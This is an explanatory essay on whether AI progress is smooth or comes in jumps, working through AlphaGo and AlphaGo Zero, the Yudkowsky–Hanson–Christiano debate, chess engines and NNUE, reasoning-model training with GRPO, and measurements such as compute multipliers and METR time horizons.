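In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, and nobody had found a good formula for judging an unfinished position. From 2006, programmers got around this with Monte Carlo tree search. Their programs played thousands of partly random games to the end, counted how often each move led to a win, and tried the promising moves more often in later games.

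AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network, trained mainly by predicting human experts' moves, gives each legal move a probability. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) reported that the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs without looking ahead. With search added, AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

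At each position in its search, AlphaGo tries the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T*/(1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *T* is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.6, while B has 0.05 and 0.4. The formula gives 0.17 for A and 0.24 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average. After many such steps, the program plays the move it has tried most.

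### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and much stronger program, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games, no hand-designed descriptions of the board and no random playouts, and it had one network instead of two. It still had the rules of Go, and its design exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

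AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned from its own search. For each position in a game against itself, the search produced a set of move probabilities π, based on how often it had tried each move, and the game eventually produced a result *z* of 1 or −1. Training adjusted the network's own probabilities *p* and its predicted result *v* to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 percent and the search settled on 40 percent, training pushed the network towards 40. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

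The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Known for | Hardware for playing | Elo |
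|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | Beat Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | | | 3,055 |

(TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.) Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Without search, its network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

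### Where the rating points came from

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. To see how much the network design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same stored games and combined each with the same search. The networks were either residual or plain, and either combined the policy and value functions or kept them separate. Residual connections added over 600 points, and combining the two functions added around 600 more. So a large part of the improvement came from merging two networks and using residual connections, which image researchers had published two years earlier. These gains aren't exact shares of the 1,446 points, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee also differed in their search and training.

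Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master helps isolate the effect of removing human knowledge. Master used the same kind of network, training algorithm and search, but its training started from human games, and it kept the hand-designed features and random playouts. Of the 1,446 Elo points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, 1,119 separate Lee from Master, so most of the improvement came before DeepMind discarded human knowledge. The remaining 327 points may partly reflect a larger network or longer training.

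DeepMind also trained AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. This shows that imitation alone is a poor way to learn Go, but not that human games are a bad starting point, since Master had used them and then improved through self-play.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

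In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that the result favored his side of his old debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson's view, accumulated knowledge about each subject mattered more than a system's basic design, or architecture, and this would keep AI from improving quickly in many areas at once. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead without buying specialized components from an industry of suppliers. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky added that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

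The ratings partly support Yudkowsky. Human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary, and design mattered a great deal. But his argument from speed needs care, because the 4 TPUs he mentioned are the hardware AlphaGo Zero plays on. Each move in its training games took about 0.4 seconds of search. If a game lasted 200 moves, the three-day run contained more than 12 years of searching, so about 1,500 searches must have been running at any moment.

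In his first reply, Hanson classed AlphaGo Zero with sorting algorithms and linear regression, as a simple general tool that does some tasks better than people. He expected researchers to find more such tools, but thought that broad abilities would still require complicated combinations of them. One reader objected that this tool had replaced such a combination, because earlier Go programs contained a lot of detail about the game. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between *N* tools and *N* + 1.

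Hanson later compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake. One such event shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. To see when this is right, suppose, using invented numbers, that the smooth view predicts an average of 0.5 jumps of this size per decade and the lumpy view predicts 2.

| Jumps in the decade | Probability on the smooth view | Probability on the lumpy view |
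|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |

One jump hardly distinguishes the two views, but three favor the lumpy view by about 14 to 1, so much depends on how people count jumps. Another reader of Hanson's first reply thought AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point, since neural networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari games. One could equally count all of these as a single jump, the arrival of large neural networks, with effects in several areas.

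In a podcast that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky answered by asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". In response, Hanson proposed a test based on how unevenly researchers cite one another's papers.

### Christiano on prior investment

Christiano didn't accept AlphaGo as an example of a clever idea producing a jump, because DeepMind had put neural networks into existing Go programs in nearly the most direct way. In a 2021 conversation, he and Yudkowsky nearly agreed about this. Yudkowsky said AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He argued that a small last step can produce a large jump, because a program with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95 percent of the final ability.

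Christiano argued that Go programs improved so suddenly because hardly anyone had invested in Go before. Small teams wrote the earlier programs, while DeepMind had far more engineers and computing power. AlphaGo Zero probably cost about $10 million, according to AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*. Christiano expected progress to look smoother if one plotted Elo against research spending. He also expected such jumps to disappear from any field that attracts large investments.

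Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky also discussed how large the jump was. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo Zero was five or six years ahead of the trend, measured in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked this unit in hindsight to make the record look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014 and redid the calculation in Elo. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After adjusting for faster hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate differences, he settled on about ten years. Because this is still a very large jump, his case depends on the claim about investment.

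Yudkowsky didn't think investors could be relied on to anticipate advances in AI and so make progress gradual. Even financial markets, where many skilled people compete, had reacted late to Covid. He also expected advanced AI to come from a research prototype, much as AlphaGo did, rather than from a mature industry.

Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, provides a small example that supports Christiano. Few people had written programs for it. A reader of Hanson's blog reported that the program that won the Arimaa challenge in 2015 had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. Ordinary work on a neglected game can evidently produce very fast progress without a new idea like AlphaGo's.

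### The same method in chess

If Go programs jumped ahead because Go had been neglected, the same method should produce a much smaller jump in chess, where programmers had competed since the 1950s. Yudkowsky guessed that chess programs improved with IBM's Deep Blue, leveled off, and improved again with DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion.

The best long record of chess engine strength comes from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The top rating was about 1,600 in 1984, 2,400 in 1997, 2,900 in 2007 and 3,500 in 2018, an average gain of about 55 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in this record equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years. The new program Rybka 3 came out that year, but the association had also switched to faster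 computers, which raised the average program's rating by about 120 points.

Deep Blue isn't in the record, because it ran on special hardware. The version that lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 had 256 chess chips and evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). An upgraded version beat him in 1997.

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017 as a single algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess engines, it won 28 games and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match under better conditions for Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a lead of about 50 points. Stockfish was gaining roughly 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of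 a version that was already a year old.

The result in shogi fell in between. AlphaZero scored 91 percent against a leading program, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Shogi programs had received less work than chess programs, which fits Christiano's explanation. But chess positions are also easier to judge with handwritten rules, such as counting the pieces, which leaves a network less to improve. The results from the three games fit both explanations.

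Chess ratings may also understate improvements because strong engines draw so often. But Stockfish has since gained well over 200 points on its 2016 version, so chess engines weren't close to their limit when AlphaZero arrived.

### Stockfish before and after NNUE

Stockfish improves mostly through tiny changes. Since 2013, volunteers' computers have played matches between the current version and one with a proposed change. The developers normally keep a change meant to add strength only if a statistical test supports it. They have tested thousands of changes this way and rejected most. A typical success adds perhaps 2 Elo points, which raises the expected score from 50 to 50.3 percent, so confirming it can take tens of thousands of games.

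In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network for judging positions that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. AlphaZero's network was so slow that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. NNUE avoids most of that slowdown by keeping a running total in its first layer. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for a knight on the old square and adds those for a knight on the new one, usually without recalculating anything for the pieces that didn't move. The engine still runs on an ordinary processor.

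NNUE made Stockfish about 90 points stronger, as much as 45 typical patches if their gains add up. In Stockfish's own records, that equals nearly two years of earlier progress. But the gain was smaller than the jump of 2008, and later releases improved no faster than those before NNUE. Neural evaluation was therefore a visible step in chess but not a break in the longer trend. Christiano had suggested waiting for one more data point, after people had refined the networks, and the later gains don't change this conclusion much.

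NNUE also drew on human knowledge, unlike AlphaGo Zero. The first version learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which combined handwritten rules with search. Some later versions learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, a public project modeled on AlphaZero.

The chess record includes only the best program each year, so it doesn't show another jump. In January 2017, *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) listed a deep-learning chess engine rated 2,412, about the level of engines from the late 1990s. By the end of the year, AlphaZero had passed Stockfish, which was rated around 3,400. Neural chess engines thus gained something like 1,000 points in a year, partly by using much more hardware, but they were weaker than conventional engines for most of that climb.

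### The four measures

AlphaGo's ideas were only modestly new. Other groups had already trained networks to predict expert moves, and researchers at Facebook combined such a network with tree search at about the same time. AlphaGo Zero's training loop was more original. Earlier researchers had trained an Atari-playing network on the results of a search, but they hadn't used the network to improve the search and then repeated the process. NNUE's main novelty was an efficient way to update a small network.

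Other groups would probably have made these advances soon afterwards. Without DeepMind, Facebook or another large company might have reached AlphaGo's level within one to three years. In May 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber published nearly the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero's, which they had developed independently for the board game Hex. The idea was therefore months away, though others might have needed another year or two to do a training run of that size. NNUE is harder to judge because few people worked on anything similar, but Leela Chess Zero's success had given chess programmers a strong reason to look for a faster network.

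One can estimate how much extra compute NNUE's improvement is equivalent to by comparing it with the gain from longer thinking time. If doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 70 Elo points, NNUE's 90-point gain is equivalent to using between two and four times the compute. No comparable estimate exists for AlphaGo, because nobody knows whether older Go programs could have reached its level with any realistic amount of compute.

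AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero rank extremely high on downstream capability within Go, but they did little directly for anyone who doesn't play it. This is largely why Hanson and Christiano gave them limited weight.

### How the baseline changes the size of the jump

AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend set by earlier Go programs. It looks less unusual among game programs as a whole, because computers had already beaten the best humans at checkers, backgammon and chess, and Go followed chess by 19 years. But Go programs then opened a remarkable lead over humans. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put AlphaGo Zero about 1,500 rating points above the best human, while chess engines were about 600 points above the best human chess player after two decades. Those figures aren't strictly comparable, because draws compress the ratings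 in chess.

The size of the jump in strength per unit of compute depends on which compute one counts. AlphaGo Zero played far better than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs. Hardware explains only a small part of the first AlphaGo's success. According to Wikipedia, the version that ran on many machines won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of about 210 Elo points, but the single-machine version won 499 of 500 games against other programs.

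The jump is considerably smaller after accounting for training compute. David Silver, who led the project, is quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* as saying AlphaGo Zero showed that "algorithms matter much more" than computing power or data. But OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. AlexNet trained for about six days on two graphics processors, and AlphaGo Zero would have needed nearly 5,000 years on the same two, so a team that had its complete algorithm in 2012 could not have trained it.

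## Reasoning models

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go determine the winner. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests give language models a similar signal. Developers now use reinforcement learning on such problems to train reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

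### How the training works

The simplest published example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a large model trained only to predict text. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, following a fixed prompt to put its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer. A program rewards each solution for a correct final answer and for using the tags properly, but doesn't check the reasoning.

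The training method is GRPO. Within each group of 16, a solution with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

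R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, producing about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of 71.0 percent.) The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favored length. In the longer solutions, the model checked its work and tried other approaches. Part of the improvement came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, which made both score and length jump.

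R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek next trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered general requests. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, so the extra stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

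### Where the parts came from

The practice of writing out steps came from chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solved more problems when the prompt contained worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with the phrase "Let's think step by step". A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes more tokens before answering can do more computation and build on its intermediate results.

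The next part was to train a model on its own successes. In STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes solutions to many problems, keeps those that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process. This is very close to reinforcement learning. If π(*y*) is the probability the model gives to a solution *y*, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

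∇E[*r*] = E[*r* ∇log π(*y*)].

When *r* is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong solutions have no effect on the update, so the method is ordinary training on the right ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each *r*, so the model also learns from wrong solutions.

Reinforcement learning for language models was established too. OpenAI had used PPO since at least 2022 to train models on human preferences. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. PPO needs a second network to predict rewards, and GRPO replaces those predictions with the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and compute.

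OpenAI had therefore combined familiar parts. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave few details of the method but showed that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. These results were new and useful, but reasoning training ranks fairly low on conceptual novelty, perhaps a little below the transformer.

### How much pretraining the gain was worth

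In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. (Pretraining is the main training on text, before any reinforcement learning.) They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models plotted against pretraining compute, used it to find the compute that would give o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, this compute multiplier was about 9.

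The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 50.6 percent of the GPQA questions correctly and o1 answered 77.3 percent, so the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 3.3. The slopes below are invented, but one of them gives roughly the published estimate.

| Effect of ten times the pretraining compute on the odds | o1's compute multiplier |
|---|---|
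| Multiplies them by 2.7 | 16 |
| Multiplies them by 3.5 | 9 |
| Multiplies them by 4.5 | 6 |

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of mathematics problems, and with other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The multipliers ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed the most reasoning, its multiplier was four times as high on the mathematics exam as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning. For example, the models improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

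Some of the pairings are also guesses. OpenAI may have built its later model o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 may differ from Claude 3.5 in more than its reasoning training. Ho and Berg add that they ignored other improvements in pretraining, which could make their estimates too low.

Epoch AI's index of its work, *AI software progress*, summarizes the result as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. That holds only for the smaller estimates of the transformer's gain, such as the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models. But their figure is based on loss, and reasoning training doesn't aim to predict ordinary text better. Measured by loss, reasoning training would probably have a multiplier of about 1, as with instruction tuning.

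### The cost of longer answers

Most compute multipliers compare models that cost about the same to run, but reasoning models cost more per answer because they write much more. Even without its extended reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and that mode multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg found that training and extended reasoning contributed about equally to the gain, so a tenfold total would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

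Whether reasoning training takes less total compute than pretraining a larger model depends on how many answers the developer has to produce. As an invented example, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters took 10²⁵ FLOPs to pretrain and writes 500 tokens per answer. Reasoning training makes it as good as a model with ten times the pretraining compute, but makes its answers 20 times as long. If the developer had instead used ten times the pretraining compute, increasing model size and data by the same factor, the model would have 3.2 times as many parameters.

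| | Reasoning model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 500 |
| Compute per answer (FLOPs) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The reasoning model uses 9 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOPs than the larger model in pretraining but 1.7 × 10¹⁵ more on every answer, so the larger model uses less compute overall after about 53 billion answers. A service that produced a billion answers a day would reach that number in under two months. Reasoning training also adds some compute, but Ho and Berg think it was less than 20 percent for these early models. In practice, developers can reserve long reasoning for the questions that need it, and they may not have enough text to pretrain the larger model.

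This is the reverse of training small models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, so a multiplier that counts only training compute overstates the gains from reasoning models. One participant in the discussion under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* also suggested that the trade between training and inference compute could make such comparisons improper. A fairer measure would fix the compute per answer as well as the training compute, or report the multiplier for several answer lengths.

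### Copying o1 and discovering it independently

R1 came out four months after o1, in the same month as another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1's release, and may have begun developing it before o1 came out.

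These months mostly measure how long it took to copy a result that OpenAI had already demonstrated. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, so rivals couldn't train their own models on it. But rivals now knew that reinforcement learning on chains of thought kept improving results, which made it less risky to spend millions of dollars on the method.

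Evidence for independent discovery must come from work done before o1 appeared in September 2024. DeepSeek was applying GRPO to mathematics seven months earlier. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had long wanted to combine language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues described training with automatically checked rewards in Tülu 3, an open project, in November 2024. This was only two months after o1, so they probably started without its influence.

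On the other hand, DeepSeek's early results weren't obviously promising. In its February paper, DeepSeek had found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but did little to widen the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the method would bring little further improvement. Without o1, the field would probably have waited six to eighteen months for an equivalent. The lower figure assumes that DeepSeek or a similar group would soon have tried the method on a much stronger base model anyway.

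Reasoning models became even easier to copy after R1. DeepSeek released several small models trained on R1's written solutions, a technique called distillation, and they did better than small models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Once a good reasoning model's written solutions are available, other developers can get much of the benefit without repeating the discovery.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

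Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the base model could already do. Their evidence comes from pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

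Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 percent of its attempts and problem B on 2 percent, but after reinforcement learning it solves A on 90 percent and never solves B.

| Attempts, *k* | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model scores far higher than the base model with one attempt per problem, but far lower with 256. Yue and colleagues found this reversal in every family of models they tested, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the base version led by about 9 points on one mathematics benchmark at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score for one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

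Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success when given many attempts, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. The team read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. Programs that must pass a set of tests are harder to get right by luck, and the base model still overtook the trained model on these when given enough attempts. The base model also gave high probability to solutions that the trained model had written. Distilled models, by contrast, beat their base models at every number of attempts, presumably because they had learned from a stronger teacher.

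These results fit the way GRPO works, since the model learns nothing from a question it never solves. But the conclusion that training adds no abilities depends on treating a 1-in-256 success as an ability. A user who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right gets no benefit from it. Yue's group acknowledges that even random text would contain the solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but argues that 128 or 1,024 attempts are a realistic limit.

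On long problems, drawing out an ability is hard to distinguish from adding one. Suppose a base model gets each step right 70 percent of the time and training raises this to 97 percent. On a 20-step problem, the success rate rises from 0.08 to 54 percent, and a patient user could have found the base model's rare successes by trying repeatedly. On a 100-step problem, it rises from about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 5 percent, and no feasible number of attempts would have produced a success from the base model, even though the improvement per step is the same.

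The experiments also used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that a model can go beyond its base when trained with a curriculum, which changes the difficulty of the material as the model learns. Yue's group had already called for better exploration and for tasks with many rounds of interaction. The group's results are good evidence about the methods of early 2025, when six popular versions of reinforcement learning performed about equally well, but they don't establish a limit for later methods.

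### Whether capability trends bent

OpenAI's first results showed a very large gain in downstream capability on problems that take several steps, and a smaller one elsewhere.

| Test, one attempt per question | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

o1's small gain on MMLU is partly an effect of the test, which had little room left for improvement. But people who compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o didn't prefer o1 for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* also reported only modest scores at the time on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

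Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether overall progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. The measures included the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon. On three of the four, one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models fit best. The second line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

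A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. Estimates of how fast the horizon grows have increased.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
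|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The last figure comes from METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, up from about an hour in March 2025. The table's drop from 165 to 131 days, reported in *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, came from a January 2026 revision of the tasks and testing software rather than from the models.

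*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the bend in 2024. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easier range before March 2025, in a period that includes the arrival of o1, so some of the apparent jump may come from the scale. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the scale can't explain the fast growth since March 2025.

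The growth rate looks solid for tasks of this type. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Progress is harder to measure where no program can check the result. Faisal reports that one of METR's new tasks required models to design an evaluation METR could use, and none produced one good enough. The best recent model came close, while every model a year earlier had clearly failed.

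### The idea and the compute spent on it later

A one-off jump followed by a steeper line suggests two separate effects. The jump is the better measure of the idea's immediate effect. The steeper line also reflects later work by developers, who spent much more on reinforcement learning, built more training problems and let models write longer answers. Epoch AI warns that its data can't separate these changes because they arrived within a few months of one another.

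As a rough comparison, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon of models answering without written reasoning had doubled only about once a year. Taken at face value, this implies that most of the recent growth depends on written reasoning. But the tasks differ from METR's, and horizons without written reasoning have since grown faster than that trend. The team's median forecast was a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028, while *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's 2026 model probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Reinforcement learning may have improved what models can do without written reasoning, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

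Compute for reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it started as a small share of total training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. If reinforcement learning begins at 1 percent of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share rises to 2.5 percent after one year, 16 percent after three and 98 percent after five. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

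If the prediction proves right, part of the steep trend after 2024 was a period of catching up that the idea made possible but that also required more compute. The transformer raised the same question of how much credit the idea deserves, since its multiplier kept growing as companies trained larger models. Both discoveries gave developers a better use for additional compute, so their measured value depends on how much compute developers went on to use.

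By late 2025, automated AI research was probably also contributing to progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes an assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this. But if METR is right, some of the progress in reasoning models since 2024 came from automated research, and attributing the whole trend to reasoning training overstates that training's effect.

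## How measurement choices make the same history look lumpy or smooth

Whether AI progress as a whole looks lumpy depends on how researchers combine many advances into one record. The best-studied record covers language models from about 2012 to 2023. By some calculations their efficiency improved steadily, and by others most of the improvement came from a single change.

### Assuming steady progress

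In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected test results for 231 models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, or about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although their data don't directly show a gain that large.

They started from the formula for loss behind the Chinchilla rule and let better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. In their main version,

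*L* = *A*/(*N*e^(*at*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*bt*))^β,

where *t* is time in years and *N* and *D* are again parameters and training tokens. The rates *a* and *b* are constants, so the fitted curve shows smooth progress whatever the true history was. Suppose efficiency stayed flat from 2012 to 2016, rose 64-fold in 2017 and then stayed flat until 2022. An exponential curve fitted to those eleven yearly values would show compute requirements halving every 15 months throughout.

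Ho's team looked for changes of pace by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but choosing other years made little difference. The team didn't think this was strong evidence of a speed-up, and warned that it had too little data to detect a modest one.

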